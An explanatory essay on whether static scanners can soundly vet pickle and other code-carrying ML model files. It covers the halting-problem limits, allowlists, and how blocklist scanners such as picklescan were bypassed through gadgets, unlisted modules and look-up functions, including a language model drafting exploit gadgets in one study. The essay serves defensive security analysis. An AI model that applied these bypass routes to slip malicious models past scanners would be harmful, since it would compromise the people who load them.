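# Whether static scanning can be sound for executable model formats

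## What is an executable model format, and what would a sound scanner have to guarantee?

A trained machine-learning model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. To share a model, a developer saves it to a file. A user then runs a program that reads the file and rebuilds the model in memory, which is called loading or deserialization. Public sites, of which Hugging Face is the largest, host millions of these files, and almost anyone can upload one.

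Files in an executable model format contain instructions as well as numbers, and those instructions can make the loading program call functions chosen by the file's maker. The most common such format is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving almost any object. Loading a pickle from the internet means running a small program that a stranger wrote. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of safer loading, lists malicious pickles on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an outsider remote control of the victim's machine. It also found pickle files in about 45 percent of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3 percent of popular repositories, but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, so its lower figure leaves out the older models that people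 still download.

The documentation for Python's *pickle* module warns: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." Many people who download models have no reason to trust the maker, so they use a static scanner, which checks a file by reading it without running it. Whether such a scanner could guarantee that a file is safe to load depends first on what happens during loading.

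### The pickle machine

Python contains a small interpreter, the pickle machine, whose only purpose is to build a Python object by following the instructions in a pickle. The pickle format has no formal specification, according to Kaitai Struct's machine-readable description of it, *Python pickle serialization format*. The closest substitute is the long comments in the source code of Python's pickletools module, which describe a pickle as "a program".

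Each instruction is an opcode, sometimes with an argument such as a number or a name. The machine executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP. It has no opcodes for looping, testing a condition or doing arithmetic. It keeps objects in a stack, where opcodes add and remove them at the top, and a memo, whose numbered slots hold objects for later opcodes to reuse. The result is the object on top of the stack at STOP.

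The manual for Python's *pickletools* gives a harmless example, the pair (1, 2), whose pickle is six opcodes long:

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 3 | notes which version of the format the file uses | empty |
| BININT1 1 | pushes the integer 1 | 1, 2 not yet present |
| BININT1 2 | pushes the integer 2 | 1, 2 |
| TUPLE2 | pops the top two objects and pushes them back as a pair | (1, 2) |
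| BINPUT 0 | copies the top object into memo slot 0 | (1, 2) |
| STOP | pops the top object and returns it | empty |

Nothing in this pickle reaches outside the machine. Current versions of Python write the same pair a little differently. Real Python shows it as seven opcodes in protocol 5, the newest version of the format. Python never retires an opcode, because old pickles have to stay readable, and Kaitai Struct now lists 68. A scanner has to handle all of them, including the ones that no modern program writes.

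### Opcodes that import, call and alter

The machine has dedicated opcodes for basic types such as integers, strings and lists, but not for a calendar date or a neural network layer. To save one of those, Python records the name of a callable (a function or class that can produce the object) and the arguments to pass to it. Qin and colleagues classify the opcodes involved by whether they import, invoke or alter.

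The GLOBAL opcode handles most imports. Two names follow it in the file, one for a module and one for an object inside it, and the machine fetches that object and pushes it onto the stack. STACK_GLOBAL does the same with names already on the stack. A few extension opcodes contain only a number, which the machine looks up in a registry that the running Python program maintains.

REDUCE pops a callable and a tuple of arguments, calls the callable with those arguments, and pushes the result. NEWOBJ creates a blank instance of a class. BUILD then restores an object's saved state, either by calling the object's own method for restoring it or by setting its attributes directly. SETITEM and APPEND modify dictionaries and lists. Qin and colleagues note that these opcodes can also modify imported objects that belong to the running program and are unrelated to the model.

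The comments in Android's copy of pickletools include a harmless example that uses all of this. A saved list contains the same small object twice, and the object has one attribute, with the value 42. On loading, the machine imports a standard helper function and the object's class. REDUCE calls the helper to make a blank object, which goes into the memo, and BUILD sets the attribute to 42. For the second entry, the machine fetches the object from the memo, so both entries refer to one object, as they did before saving. In the oldest versions of the format, even a short string of bytes takes an import and a call to load.

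According to the same comments, the machine has "no function calls". This is true only in the sense that a pickle cannot define its own functions. REDUCE calls ordinary Python code, which can delete files, open network connections and start other programs. An attacker also doesn't always need REDUCE. *Never a dill moment*, by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that importing a module for the first time executes code in that module.

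Legitimate models use these opcodes constantly. A model is an object built from other objects, many of them from classes defined by a library, and the library's developers can specify which function should rebuild each one. According to Qin and colleagues, certain image-recognition models in the YOLO family need customised and even potentially harmful callables to rebuild the part that detects objects. A scanner that treated every call as an attack would therefore reject many legitimate models.

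Before version 2.3, Python's unpickler checked that certain callables were marked safe before calling them. Python's developers then removed the checks, and in a comment on the change they described "the abandonment of any pretense" that loading untrusted pickles might be safe. Nobody had done the security analysis needed to guarantee safety, and the developers saw no use that would justify the work.

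### Other formats that carry code

Pickle is the most permissive of the executable formats, but Kellas and colleagues also name TorchScript, in which the machine-learning library PyTorch can save a model along with its code, and H5, a file type used by the neural-network library Keras. A Keras file can contain a Lambda layer, which runs code supplied by the model's author. Promptfoo's *model audit*, the manual for another scanner, lists such layers among the things the scanner looks for. The TensorFlow library's SavedModel format stores a graph of predefined operations, but some of those operations read and write files, and the page for Protect AI's *ModelScan* shows a model that could use them to copy a user's cloud credentials.

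A data-only format, such as safetensors, holds numbers and labels in a fixed layout and has no instruction for calling anything.

### Scanners and restricted loaders

Most scanners for pickles work from lists of names. A blocklist scanner flags callables that its makers consider dangerous and lets everything else through. ModelScan, for example, reads the file byte by byte, as if it were text, and looks for signatures of unsafe code. Hugging Face uses picklescan, which reports dangerous imports by name. Qin and colleagues class picklescan as a hybrid because it combines a blocklist with a list of names known to be safe.

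An allowlist scanner refuses any callable that is not on its list. Trail of Bits' Fickling works this way in the version described in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). Its developers inspected 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and added the innocuous imports to the list.

A restricted loader applies a list during loading rather than before it. It replaces Python's normal unpickler and blocks a forbidden callable when the file references it. Python's documentation explains how to write one by overriding the method that looks up names. Fickling also has a restricted loading mode, so one allowlist can serve for both scanning and loading.

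A clean scan guarantees less than it may appear to. PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* defines picklescan's exit code 0 as "scan did not find malware". When an early version of Fickling scanned a pickle of a plain list, it reported nothing overtly unsafe but still warned the user not to load the file if it came from an untrusted source.

### Sound and complete

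A scanner is sound if it never accepts a harmful file (a false negative), and complete if it never rejects a harmless one (a false positive). Both properties must hold for every possible file, including files that nobody has made yet.

| | The file is harmless | The file is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Scanner accepts** | correct | false negative (the scanner is not sound) |
| **Scanner rejects** | false positive (the scanner is not complete) | correct |

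Some fields use these words the other way round. In logic, a sound system proves only true statements. By that definition, a sound tool that reports "this file is safe" has no false negatives, which matches the usage here, but a sound tool that reports "this is a bug" raises no false alarms.

A scanner that rejects every file is sound because it never accepts a malicious one. On the test collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models that Qin and colleagues assembled, it would catch all 92 malicious models but also reject all 959 harmless ones. A scanner that accepts every file is complete, but just as useless. Sound scanners therefore exist, and the question is how many harmless files a scanner has to reject to be sound.

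The example has a real parallel. In a preliminary test, Qin and colleagues ran Fickling on harmless files for which Hugging Face's own scan had returned either no valid result or the label "unsafe". Fickling flagged 99.6 percent of the files it managed to scan.

The qualifier "managed to scan" also matters, because scanners sometimes crash or do not support a file's type. ModelScan has a separate exit code for each case. In the same researchers' preliminary test sets, it completed its scan on 69.8 percent of the files. A failed scan cannot be placed in the table until someone decides what to do with the file. If a company loads every file that did not trigger an alarm, each failed scan counts as an acceptance, and a harmful file that crashes the scanner gets loaded.

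### Stating the guarantee

The word "harmful" has done a lot of work so far without a definition. Whether a file does harm depends on more than the file. Let F be the file, L the program that loads it, and E the environment: the Python version, the installed packages and the state of the running program on the machine in question. Let P be a policy, a list of what loading may do. The property that a user wants is then:

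> When L loads F in E, nothing happens that P does not permit.

A scanner is sound, for a given policy and a given range of loaders and environments, if loading any file it accepts complies with the policy for every loader and environment in that range. It is complete if it accepts every file that meets this condition.

Scanners usually see only the file F, but what F does also depends on the environment that loads it. A pickle contains a function's name but not its code, and Python looks up the name on the machine that loads the file. Pickle's designers chose this for classes so that when a programmer fixes a bug in a class, old pickles pick up the fix. The same bytes can therefore do different things on two machines, or on one machine before and after an upgrade. If the guarantee had to cover every conceivable environment, a sound scanner would have to reject any file that imports anything,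 because in some environment the imported name refers to hostile code. A usable guarantee has to name the packages and versions it covers.

The loader matters because frameworks often pack pickles into archives. L follows its own loading path, the steps by which it unpacks the file and finds the pickles. A scanner that unpacks the archive differently may judge a different program from the one L runs. Python also lets a pickle refer to outside objects by an identifier whose meaning is left to the loading program, so the file doesn't contain that part of the pickle's behaviour.

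A scanner's guarantee also depends on its policy, which defines what loading a file may do. A ban on opening files would reject a harmless class in Python's documentation that reopens a text file when loaded, so that it can resume reading at the right line. Kellas and colleagues chose a policy under which loading a model may use only the callables that its library needs to rebuild it. The policy also covers code that runs after loading, for instance because the pickle has overwritten one of the model's methods. It excludes tampering with the weights and attacks that only make the loading program hang or crash, so a file could satisfy the policy and still contain a model trained to misbehave.

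## Does undecidability apply to a format that has no loops?

A question about programs is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1936. If "is this file harmful?" is also undecidable, no scanner can answer it correctly for every file.

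The pickle machine (PM) has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. A pickle of 500 opcodes that called no functions would stop after at most 500 steps, and a scanner could trace those steps to work out everything it did, so undecidability would not apply to it. Trail of Bits remarks that from a description of the machine, "one might reasonably conclude that the PM is not Turing-complete". A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that a computer program can, given enough time and memory.

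The pickle machine on its own is not Turing-complete, but a pickle can also call Python functions. The machine makes each call only once, but a single call can run for any length of time. The easiest way for a pickle to get full computing power is to call a built-in Python function that runs text as code, which lets it use all of Python, including loops. A scanner could prevent this by refusing any file that names such a function, but a pickle that calls only harmless-looking functions is harder to deal with.

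### Computing with harmless functions

Branching is easy to imitate in pickle. *Python Pickle Documentation*, an unofficial guide by Legoclones, gives an example in which a dictionary pairs each possible answer to a question with a function. The program looks up the user's answer and calls the matching function, so it needs no "if" instruction. The guide also mentions a 2023 hacking competition puzzle that made the pickle machine jump by moving the position from which the unpickler reads its input.

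*Pickle.loads is Turing complete*, a page by Gilbert189 on a wiki about experimental programming languages, gives a full construction that runs programs in a tiny language called Tip while the pickle loads. The function pickle.loads is one of Python's ordinary ways to load a pickle.

A Tip program is a list of fractions and a starting integer. At each step, Tip divides the current integer by the length of the list and uses the remainder to choose a fraction, counting from zero. It multiplies the integer by that fraction and drops anything after the decimal point. The program ends when the integer reaches 0. Gilbert189's sample program has six fractions, which are 1/4, 196,608, 16, 0, 3 and 16, and it starts from 1:

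| Current integer | Remainder after division by 6 | Fraction chosen | New integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 196,608 | 196,608 |
| 196,608 | 0 | 1/4 | 49,152 |
| 49,152 | 0 | 1/4 | 12,288 |
| 12,288 | 0 | 1/4 | 3,072 |
| 3,072, then 768, 192, 48 and 12 | 0 each time | 1/4 | 3 at the end |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0, and the program ends |

The program repeats one action eight times and then does something different when the remainder changes, so it has the loop and the condition that the pickle machine lacks. If the second fraction were 1 instead of 196,608, the integer would stay at 1 and the program would never end.

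Such a simple rule can carry out any computation because one integer can store several counters as exponents of prime numbers. For example, 2³ × 3⁵ stores a 3 and a 5. Multiplying it by 3/2 subtracts one from the first counter and adds one to the second. The remainder after dividing by 2 shows whether the first counter is empty, since 2 divides the integer only if that counter is above zero. A program that can raise, lower and test a few counters can simulate any other program, although very slowly.

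The mathematician John Conway used this idea in FRACTRAN, a language whose programs are also lists of fractions with a starting integer. Huryn (2018), in *What is FRACTRAN?*, describes it as Turing-complete. Tip's rule differs slightly because the remainder picks the fraction. However, Knight (2026), in *A Small Collatz Rule without the Plus One*, recounts that Conway also built a rule of exactly this form that simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. FRACTRAN programs can be converted into the same form. A FRACTRAN program stops when none of its fractions gives a whole number, so the Tip version has a 0 in its list for each remainder where that happens.

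Even a short list can be hard to predict. Knight's own rule has 30 cases, and it reproduces the Collatz process, which halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. Where Collatz goes from 3 to 10, Knight's rule goes from 2³ to 2¹⁰ in 14 multiplications. When Knight wrote, mathematicians had tried and failed for 75 years to prove that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

Gilbert189 runs Tip inside a pickle using Python iterators, which compute their next item only on request. The pickle makes a one-item list for the current integer and a longer list for the fractions. It then calls standard functions to build a chain of iterators that fetch an item from a list, take a remainder, multiply, and store the result. Each request to the chain performs one Tip step. Several of the iterators need the same one-item list, which the pickle retrieves from its memo.

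The outermost link is a filter that discards items until the integer reaches 0. The pickle's last call requests one item from this filter, which has to run the whole Tip program to produce it. Each opcode still executes only once, and the loop runs inside that last call, in Python's own library code. Apart from a function that prints the program's progress, the pickle calls only functions for arithmetic, lists and iterators. None of them opens a file, uses the network or runs text as code.

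Whether unpickling is Turing-complete therefore depends on which callables a pickle can reach. It would no longer be Turing-complete if the loader blocked these functions and every other set of functions that could replace them.

### Rice's theorem and the halting reduction

Undecidability extends well beyond halting. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) considered properties of a program's results, such as "produces the number 7 at some point", rather than properties of its text, such as "contains the word *print*". By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a given property of the first kind and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Rice added a qualification that matters for scanners: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

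Rice's original theorem concerns the results a program returns, but harm is usually an action, such as sending a password over the network. A program can act without ever returning a result. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) therefore restates the theorem for traces, which are the sequences of actions that programs perform. The proof uses a reduction, showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be unsolvable.

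The reduction for pickles starts with a policy that permits arithmetic and forbids opening a network connection, and with an arbitrary program P and its input.

1. Translate P into a Tip program that reaches 0 if P finishes and runs forever if P doesn't.
2. Write a pickle, F(P), that first runs this Tip program and then opens a network connection.
3. The pickle machine executes opcodes in order, so it reaches the network call only after the Tip program has ended.
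4. If P halts, loading F(P) breaks the policy. If P never halts, loading F(P) does arithmetic forever and never breaks the policy.

So F(P) is harmful exactly when P halts. If a scanner always answered and was right about every file, anyone could find out whether P halts by writing F(P), which can be done mechanically without running P, and scanning it. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so no such scanner exists.

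The argument holds even if the loader, Python version and installed packages are fixed, so it doesn't depend on uncertainty about the user's machine. Kellas and colleagues treat an endless load as harmless, but the argument doesn't depend on that either. If the policy counted an endless load as harmful, the same argument would work without the network call, because the file would be harmless exactly when P halts.

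### The same limit in virus detection

Cohen (1984) demonstrated this limit for virus detection in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs and supposed that some procedure D could recognise every virus. He then described a "contradictory virus" that contains a copy of D and runs it on itself. D is wrong whichever answer it gives, because the program infects nothing if D returns "virus" and infects other programs if D returns "not a virus".

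The same construction works against any pickle scanner that an attacker can copy. Once pickles can run arbitrary computations, a file could contain the scanner, run it on the file itself during loading, and do something malicious only if the scanner reports the file as clean. This shows a bit more than the halting reduction, because it identifies a specific file that a given scanner misclassifies.

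Cohen proved that every detector gets some virus wrong, but the virus may differ from one detector to the next, so each individual virus could still have a detector. In *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, Chess and White (2000) proved that a single virus can defeat all detectors. Their virus changes its own code as it spreads, and each new copy may contain a randomly chosen program in one of its subroutines. For any detector, some possible version of the virus contains that detector and does the opposite of what its verdict implies. No algorithm can therefore recognise every version of this virus without flagging some harmless program. This holds even if the detector is allowed to report this virus in programs infected with a different one.

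Chess and White thought that the immediate practical impact of both results was small. The programs that a detector gets wrong are odd ones that differ from a real virus by a line or so, and no user would mind a false alarm about them. But they wrote that Cohen's result does allow us to dismiss, without detailed study, any claim that a product correctly detects all possible viruses, known and unknown. The same applies to any claim that a pickle scanner catches every malicious file and raises no false alarms.

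In a review of malware analysis, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several more undecidable problems, including detecting behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Pickles can behave this way too. Trail of Bits points out that code injected into one could alter a model depending on the time of day or the machine's name or internet address.

### Conservative scanners

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) states the theorem for analysing what arbitrary programs do: no method can be sound, complete and decidable at once, where "decidable" means that the method always gives an answer in finite time. The theorem rules out only the combination of all three, so a scanner can still have any two.

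A tool that doesn't have to finish on every file could simulate loading step by step and report harm as soon as the file does something forbidden. It would eventually catch every harmful file and never raise a false alarm, but it would run forever on a harmless file that never finishes loading. In practice, scans have a deadline. If a scan misses its deadline, as when it crashes, accepting the file makes the tool unsound and rejecting it makes the tool incomplete.

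A forbidden act proves that a file is harmful, but while the file is still running, the absence of such an act doesn't prove that it is harmless. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) studies this asymmetry for AI agents, and the file F(P) shows it for pickles. Suppose a sound scanner eventually accepted every harmless file, even if it sometimes ran forever on harmful ones. One could then decide whether P halts by running P and scanning F(P) at the same time. If P halts, the run ends. If P never halts, F(P) is harmless and the scanner eventually accepts it. The procedure gives an answer in both cases, so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A sound scanner must therefore fail to accept some harmless files, even with unlimited time.

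It follows that there is no best sound scanner. Any sound scanner fails to accept some harmless file, which its makers could find and add as an exception. The new scanner would still be sound and would accept more files than the old one, but it too would fail to accept some harmless file.

Exact classification, which accepts every harmless file and no others, is impossible for pickles that can call anything. A scanner can still classify conservatively by accepting only the files it can establish are harmless, and every sound scanner for such pickles does this. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a survey of software failures and ways to prevent them, lists conservative static analysis among the standard responses to undecidability.

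The same survey describes "soundy" tools, which developers build to be sound except in certain situations known to experts. This can be reasonable for finding bugs, since programmers don't deliberately put bugs where the tool is weakest, but an attacker can read the list of exceptions and build a file that exploits one.

A conservative scanner needs to check a property that it can always determine, such as whether a pickle names only callables from an approved list. The scanner can check this by going through the opcodes once, keeping its own copy of the stack and the memo, and making no calls. The names for GLOBAL are in the file, while those for STACK_GLOBAL are normally strings that earlier opcodes pushed, so the scanner has them in its copy of the stack. If a name comes from anywhere else, such as the result of a function call, the scanner refuses the file.

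This procedure always ends because each opcode takes a limited amount of work. The pickle machine's lack of loops does not prevent undecidability, but it makes this analysis easier because a pickle has only one path to check, while a program in a language with branches can have many. The exception is a pickle that calls a function able to move the reading position or load a second pickle, and A can leave such functions out. Fickling's list of permitted imports, which Trail of Bits describes as enforceable with one line of code, is a working check of this kind.

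This question concerns the text of the pickle, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Whether loading the pickle *runs* only approved code is a different question, about behaviour. *Intent-Driven Computing* classes a nearly identical property, "This agent only accesses approved APIs", as behavioural and therefore undecidable for arbitrary programs. An approved function may call others that aren't on the list, and if A included Gilbert189's iterator functions, the check would pass pickles that run any Tip program. Whether passing the check guarantees safety therefore depends on what A contains.

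Work on security policies reached a matching conclusion. According to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider found that static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable policies. To enforce any other policy, a static scanner has to substitute a stricter one that it can decide, so it also rejects harmless files that break the stricter policy.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* notes that suitable restrictions on programs can make their behaviour decidable. Cohen (1984) listed systems without general computing power among the few that could be protected from viruses, though he doubted that such systems were of practical interest. Data-only formats apply the same kind of restriction to files.

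### Objections

Turing's proof is about machines with unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A computer with finite memory and no outside input has a finite number of possible states, and if it ever returns to an earlier one, it will repeat itself forever. In principle, one could therefore decide whether any program halts on it by running the program until it stops or a state recurs. But a scanner couldn't finish this calculation because there are too many states. Thirty-four bytes of memory already have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, and a machine with 16 gigabytes has 2 to the power of about 137 billion.

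A time limit on loading makes an exact answer possible for one file on one machine. If the loader stops after a billion steps, a harmful file has to do its harm within those steps, and a scanner can easily simulate that many. But the scanner would then be running the file in an imitation of Python and all the packages it uses, which is no longer static scanning. No exact scanner can take far less time than the limit on every file, because a file could run that scanner on itself while loading, as Cohen's virus does, and still have time to do the opposite of what the scanner predicted.

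Even with a time limit, a scanner also has to account for files that behave differently on different machines. Rice showed that his theorem doesn't depend on programs that run forever. It still holds for functions that return a value for every input, because the property concerns the results for all of infinitely many inputs. For a pickle, the inputs are facts about the environment, such as the date or the installed packages. A time limit keeps the number of facts a file can check finite, but a file that checks 100 yes-or-no facts could behave in up to 2¹⁰⁰ different ways, which is too many to test. A limit on loading time also doesn't restrict code that runs after loading.

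Machine learning doesn't escape the theorem either, because a trained network is still an algorithm and can't be right about every file. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) trains a classifier to recognise malicious pickles from features of their opcodes, and others use language models for similar work. Such models can still be right about a great many files. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested leading language models on the termination problems from a software verification competition and found that they came close to specialised analysers in accuracy. The models were much worse at producing valid proofs of their answers, and they did worse on longer programs. A sound scanner needs a proof, or some other reason why its acceptance can't be wrong, because the user can't tell a correct guess from an incorrect one.

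The best objection is that nobody saves a neural network as F(P), a chain of iterators that simulates another computer, so a scanner could refuse every such file and no user would notice. Chess and White similarly argued that antivirus programs would raise false alarms about an enormous number of objects, but that most of those objects will never exist on anyone's computer. The theorem proves that a sound scanner refuses some harmless files, but not that anyone wants to load them.

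This is a good reason not to treat undecidability as proof that scanning is hopeless, but it supports only scanners that refuse what they can't verify. A scanner can't soundly accept unusual files on the grounds that harmless models are never unusual, since attackers choose what their files look like. Harmless models can also be unusual enough to be refused. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, the allowlist-based loader that Kellas and colleagues built, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its evaluation. It refused 36 of the 51 YOLO models in the test and 15 of the other 201 models, or about 7 percent. These refusals depend on which functions library developers chose for rebuilding their models and on how well a checker can tell what those functions do, not on Rice's theorem.

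## Why can a scanner not simply list the dangerous functions?

A blocklist needs an entry for every harmful function that a pickle might reach on a user's machine, and its makers don't know what is on that machine. They would have this problem even if they could always tell whether a pickle could do harm with a given Python function. A blocklist seems to avoid undecidability because its makers decide in advance which callables are dangerous and the scanner only compares names, which it can always do.

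### Which functions a pickle can name

A pickle can name any callable that Python can import on the machine that loads the file. On one machine at one moment, this set is finite and consists of the functions and classes in Python's standard library and the installed packages. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, put the number of functions in the standard library and other widely used libraries in the tens of thousands, which a patient team could review.

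The set of available functions has no limit across all machines. Anyone can publish a new package on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages, and many companies use private packages that no scanner's maker has seen. The set also grows after the scan. A user may scan a file in January and load it in June, after an upgrade has added functions to a package that the scanner's makers had reviewed.

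Trail of Bits argues that an effective blocklist would have to cover the possible imports from virtually every Python library, which is "impossible in practice". To demonstrate the gaps, the company uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face. The file used an unlisted import to fetch a different, attacker-controlled model, and the site's scanners did not flag it. Kellas and colleagues also built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. One used callables missing from the scanners' lists, and the other reached listed callables indirectly. Both groups develop allowlist tools, so they have a reason to look for faults in blocklists, but a file that passes a scan and then runs an attacker's code is strong evidence of such a fault.

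However, an attacker can use only functions that the victim has installed, so Liu and colleagues searched the standard library and packages that AI developers are likely to have already. Installing PyTorch, for instance, also installs NumPy and SymPy. A scanner's makers could search the same places, and if they limited their guarantee to one Python version and a few named packages, they would have a finite list to complete.

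### Three ways a blocklist fails

The simplest way such a list can fail is by omitting a harmful function. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-18* (2025), an entry in an open database of software weaknesses, records that early versions of picklescan did not list a standard tool for installing software. A model could use that tool to download and install a malicious package, and picklescan would still report the model as clean.

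A list can also include a function under one name and miss it under another. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-153* (2025), picklescan compared module names exactly until version 0.0.30, so an entry for a package did not cover the modules inside it. Some omissions are deliberate, because harmless models, such as the YOLO family, need functions that can also do harm.

The second way uses a harmless-looking function that wraps a harmful one. Python's libraries contain many testing, debugging and configuration tools that pass their input to a function that runs code or starts other programs. Such a tool is called a gadget. It has a legitimate use, but an attacker who controls its input controls what runs. The pickle contains only the wrapper's name, while the harmful function's name is in the library's source code on the user's machine, which the scanner doesn't check. GitLab's *GHSA-fj43-3qmq-673f*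 (2025) describes a gadget in NumPy that picklescan failed to detect.

The scanner's makers therefore have to list the harmful function, every function that passes its input to it, every function that passes its input to one of those, and so on. They can't block whole packages instead, because harmless models need some functions from the same packages. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickles and found 36 callables that PyTorch's restricted loader refused, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy.

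The third way uses a function that takes a name as text and returns the function with that name. A pickle can import this look-up function, give it the name of a harmful function, and call the result. The harmful name then appears in the file as an ordinary string, like the label of a layer in a neural network, so a scanner that checks only imports never compares it with the list.

Leaving out a look-up function weakens a blocklist much more than leaving out a wrapper. A missing wrapper gives the attacker one harmful function, and one new entry fixes that, whereas a missing look-up function gives the attacker every function on the list. If a list of 1,000 entries lacks one general look-up function, it protects no better than an empty list against an attacker who knows this, and adding another 1,000 harmful functions would not help.

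Picklescan had this gap until version 1.0.4. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and reports that an attacker could bypass every entry on the blocklist through one function in the standard library. The people who reported the flaw confirmed at least 11 ways to run an attacker's commands, and picklescan marked all of them as clean.

The same entry warns that blocking this function leaves others that do similar work. Liu and colleagues had already shown this problem with Python's usual built-in function for fetching part of an object by name, which every scanner they studied banned. They found four functions that could replace it and substituted them wherever an attack needed the banned function. When they checked the attacks again, all 100 still worked.

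OSV's entry also suggests searching the text that a pickle passes to its functions for anything that resembles a function name. This would catch careless attackers, but a pickle can compute text as well as store it, so finding no suspicious text doesn't show that the file is safe. A scanner could instead reject any file that calls something it can't identify, but it would then be doing more than applying a blocklist, which rejects only the functions on it.

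### A systematic search for gadgets

Most reports of gadgets come from people who found one or a few, but Liu and colleagues methodically searched the standard library of one Python version and the packages NumPy, SymPy and Pandas.

Their program first collected about 1,800 functions that called a known dangerous function. It then checked whether an outsider's input could reach that call, which left 447 candidates. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, read the code of each candidate and tried to write a working attack. The system ran each attempt in a test and returned any error messages to the model so that it could try again.

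The model produced 108 attacks that passed the automatic test, and 104 of them worked when the researchers checked by hand. The researchers then added 29 gadgets themselves. The model had tried and failed on 16 of these. The other 13 relied on dangerous functions that the researchers had not thought to include in the list the search started from.

The total of 133 gadgets includes 68 that run code of the attacker's choice. Most of the others read or write files, and more than half of the total are in the standard library, which every Python user has. When Liu and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, they reported that 89 percent of the gadgets passed the best of the four scanners they tested, an online service run by Protect AI. Almost all of them passed the other three. (The paper also found that scanners often fail to unpack model files in the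 way that the loading program does, which is a separate problem.)

The 89 percent figure is the share of a new batch of attack gadgets that the best scanner missed, and it is weak evidence of what share of real attacks would get through. Liu and colleagues counted a function as a gadget only if, as far as they knew, it was absent from the scanners' blocklists. This excluded the best-known dangerous functions and made a high figure likely from the start.

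The figure of 133 underestimates the number of gadgets even in these four libraries. The researchers checked a random sample of 150 functions that their program had discarded and found that 8 were potentially exploitable. The program discarded roughly 1,350 functions, so at the same rate about 70 of them would be gadgets.

### The record of one scanner

Picklescan's history in 2025 shows how often a scanner that relies on a blocklist needs fixing. Early that year the security company Sonatype reported four weaknesses. According to Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan*, one was the unlisted installation tool and the other three concerned how picklescan found and unpacked files. The maintainer fixed all four promptly. Further reports covered NumPy functions in April, more unlisted functions in August, and the problem with exact module names in September.

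*picklescan — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* lists 58 records for picklescan from the CVE Program, which assigns standard reference numbers to publicly known software weaknesses. The latest entry is dated 4 July 2026. *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities*, a second site that collects the programme's data, lists the same total. Some of the 58 records cover the archive problems Sonatype reported rather than gaps in the blocklist.

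The dates of these records don't reliably show when people found the weaknesses. The 30 most recent records all appeared between 23 June and 4 July 2026, but 29 of them have reference numbers from 2025. GitLab's *GHSA-f54q-57x4-jg88* (2025) describes one of these weaknesses and is dated 26 August 2025, more than ten months before the corresponding CVE record.

Reports of weaknesses also became more common in software of every kind. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) counted 10,492 reviewed reports in GitHub's database for 2026 up to 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. The growing number of reports about picklescan therefore doesn't show by itself that blocklists are getting worse. There is also little sign that criminals have used these gaps. Public attack code exists for 54 of the 58, but none is in the catalogue of weaknesses known to have been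 exploited kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

### Is the supply of gadgets running out?

Defenders of blocklists can reply that every report improves the list. Liu and colleagues agree, and recommend that hosting sites keep adding new gadgets to their scanners. They write that the industry regards this approach as the best compromise between security and convenience. Protect AI upgraded its online scanner after receiving some of their reports.

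The security company Snyk lists the known weaknesses in each version of picklescan. The counts below come from Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities*, as the page stood when version 1.0.0 was the latest:

| Picklescan version | Release date | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.20 | 12 February 2025 | 27 |
| 0.0.26 | 7 April 2025 | 20 |
| 0.0.28 | 22 August 2025 | 12 |
| 0.0.32 | 14 November 2025 | 8 |
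| 0.0.33 | 26 December 2025 | 3 |
| 1.0.0 | 9 January 2026 | 0 |

Snyk's count fell because the maintainer was fixing reported weaknesses. It could not include unreported ones, so the fall does not show that the list was nearly complete. On 2 February, GitLab's *GHSA-9m3x-qqw2-h32h* (2026) reported that a simple disguise could hide a call to one of the best-known dangerous functions. On 3 March, GitLab's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (2026) reported that picklescan's list lacked at least seven standard-library modules that could run an attacker's commands directly. The look-up function that defeated the whole list also became public in March, and it affected every earlier version. Version 1.0.0 therefore had no known weaknesses in January but offered no protection against anyone who had found that function.

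A better test would be for a second team to search the same libraries independently. If it found almost nothing that the first team had missed, few gadgets would probably remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. None of the figures above comes from such a comparison, so they can't be used to estimate how many gadgets are left.

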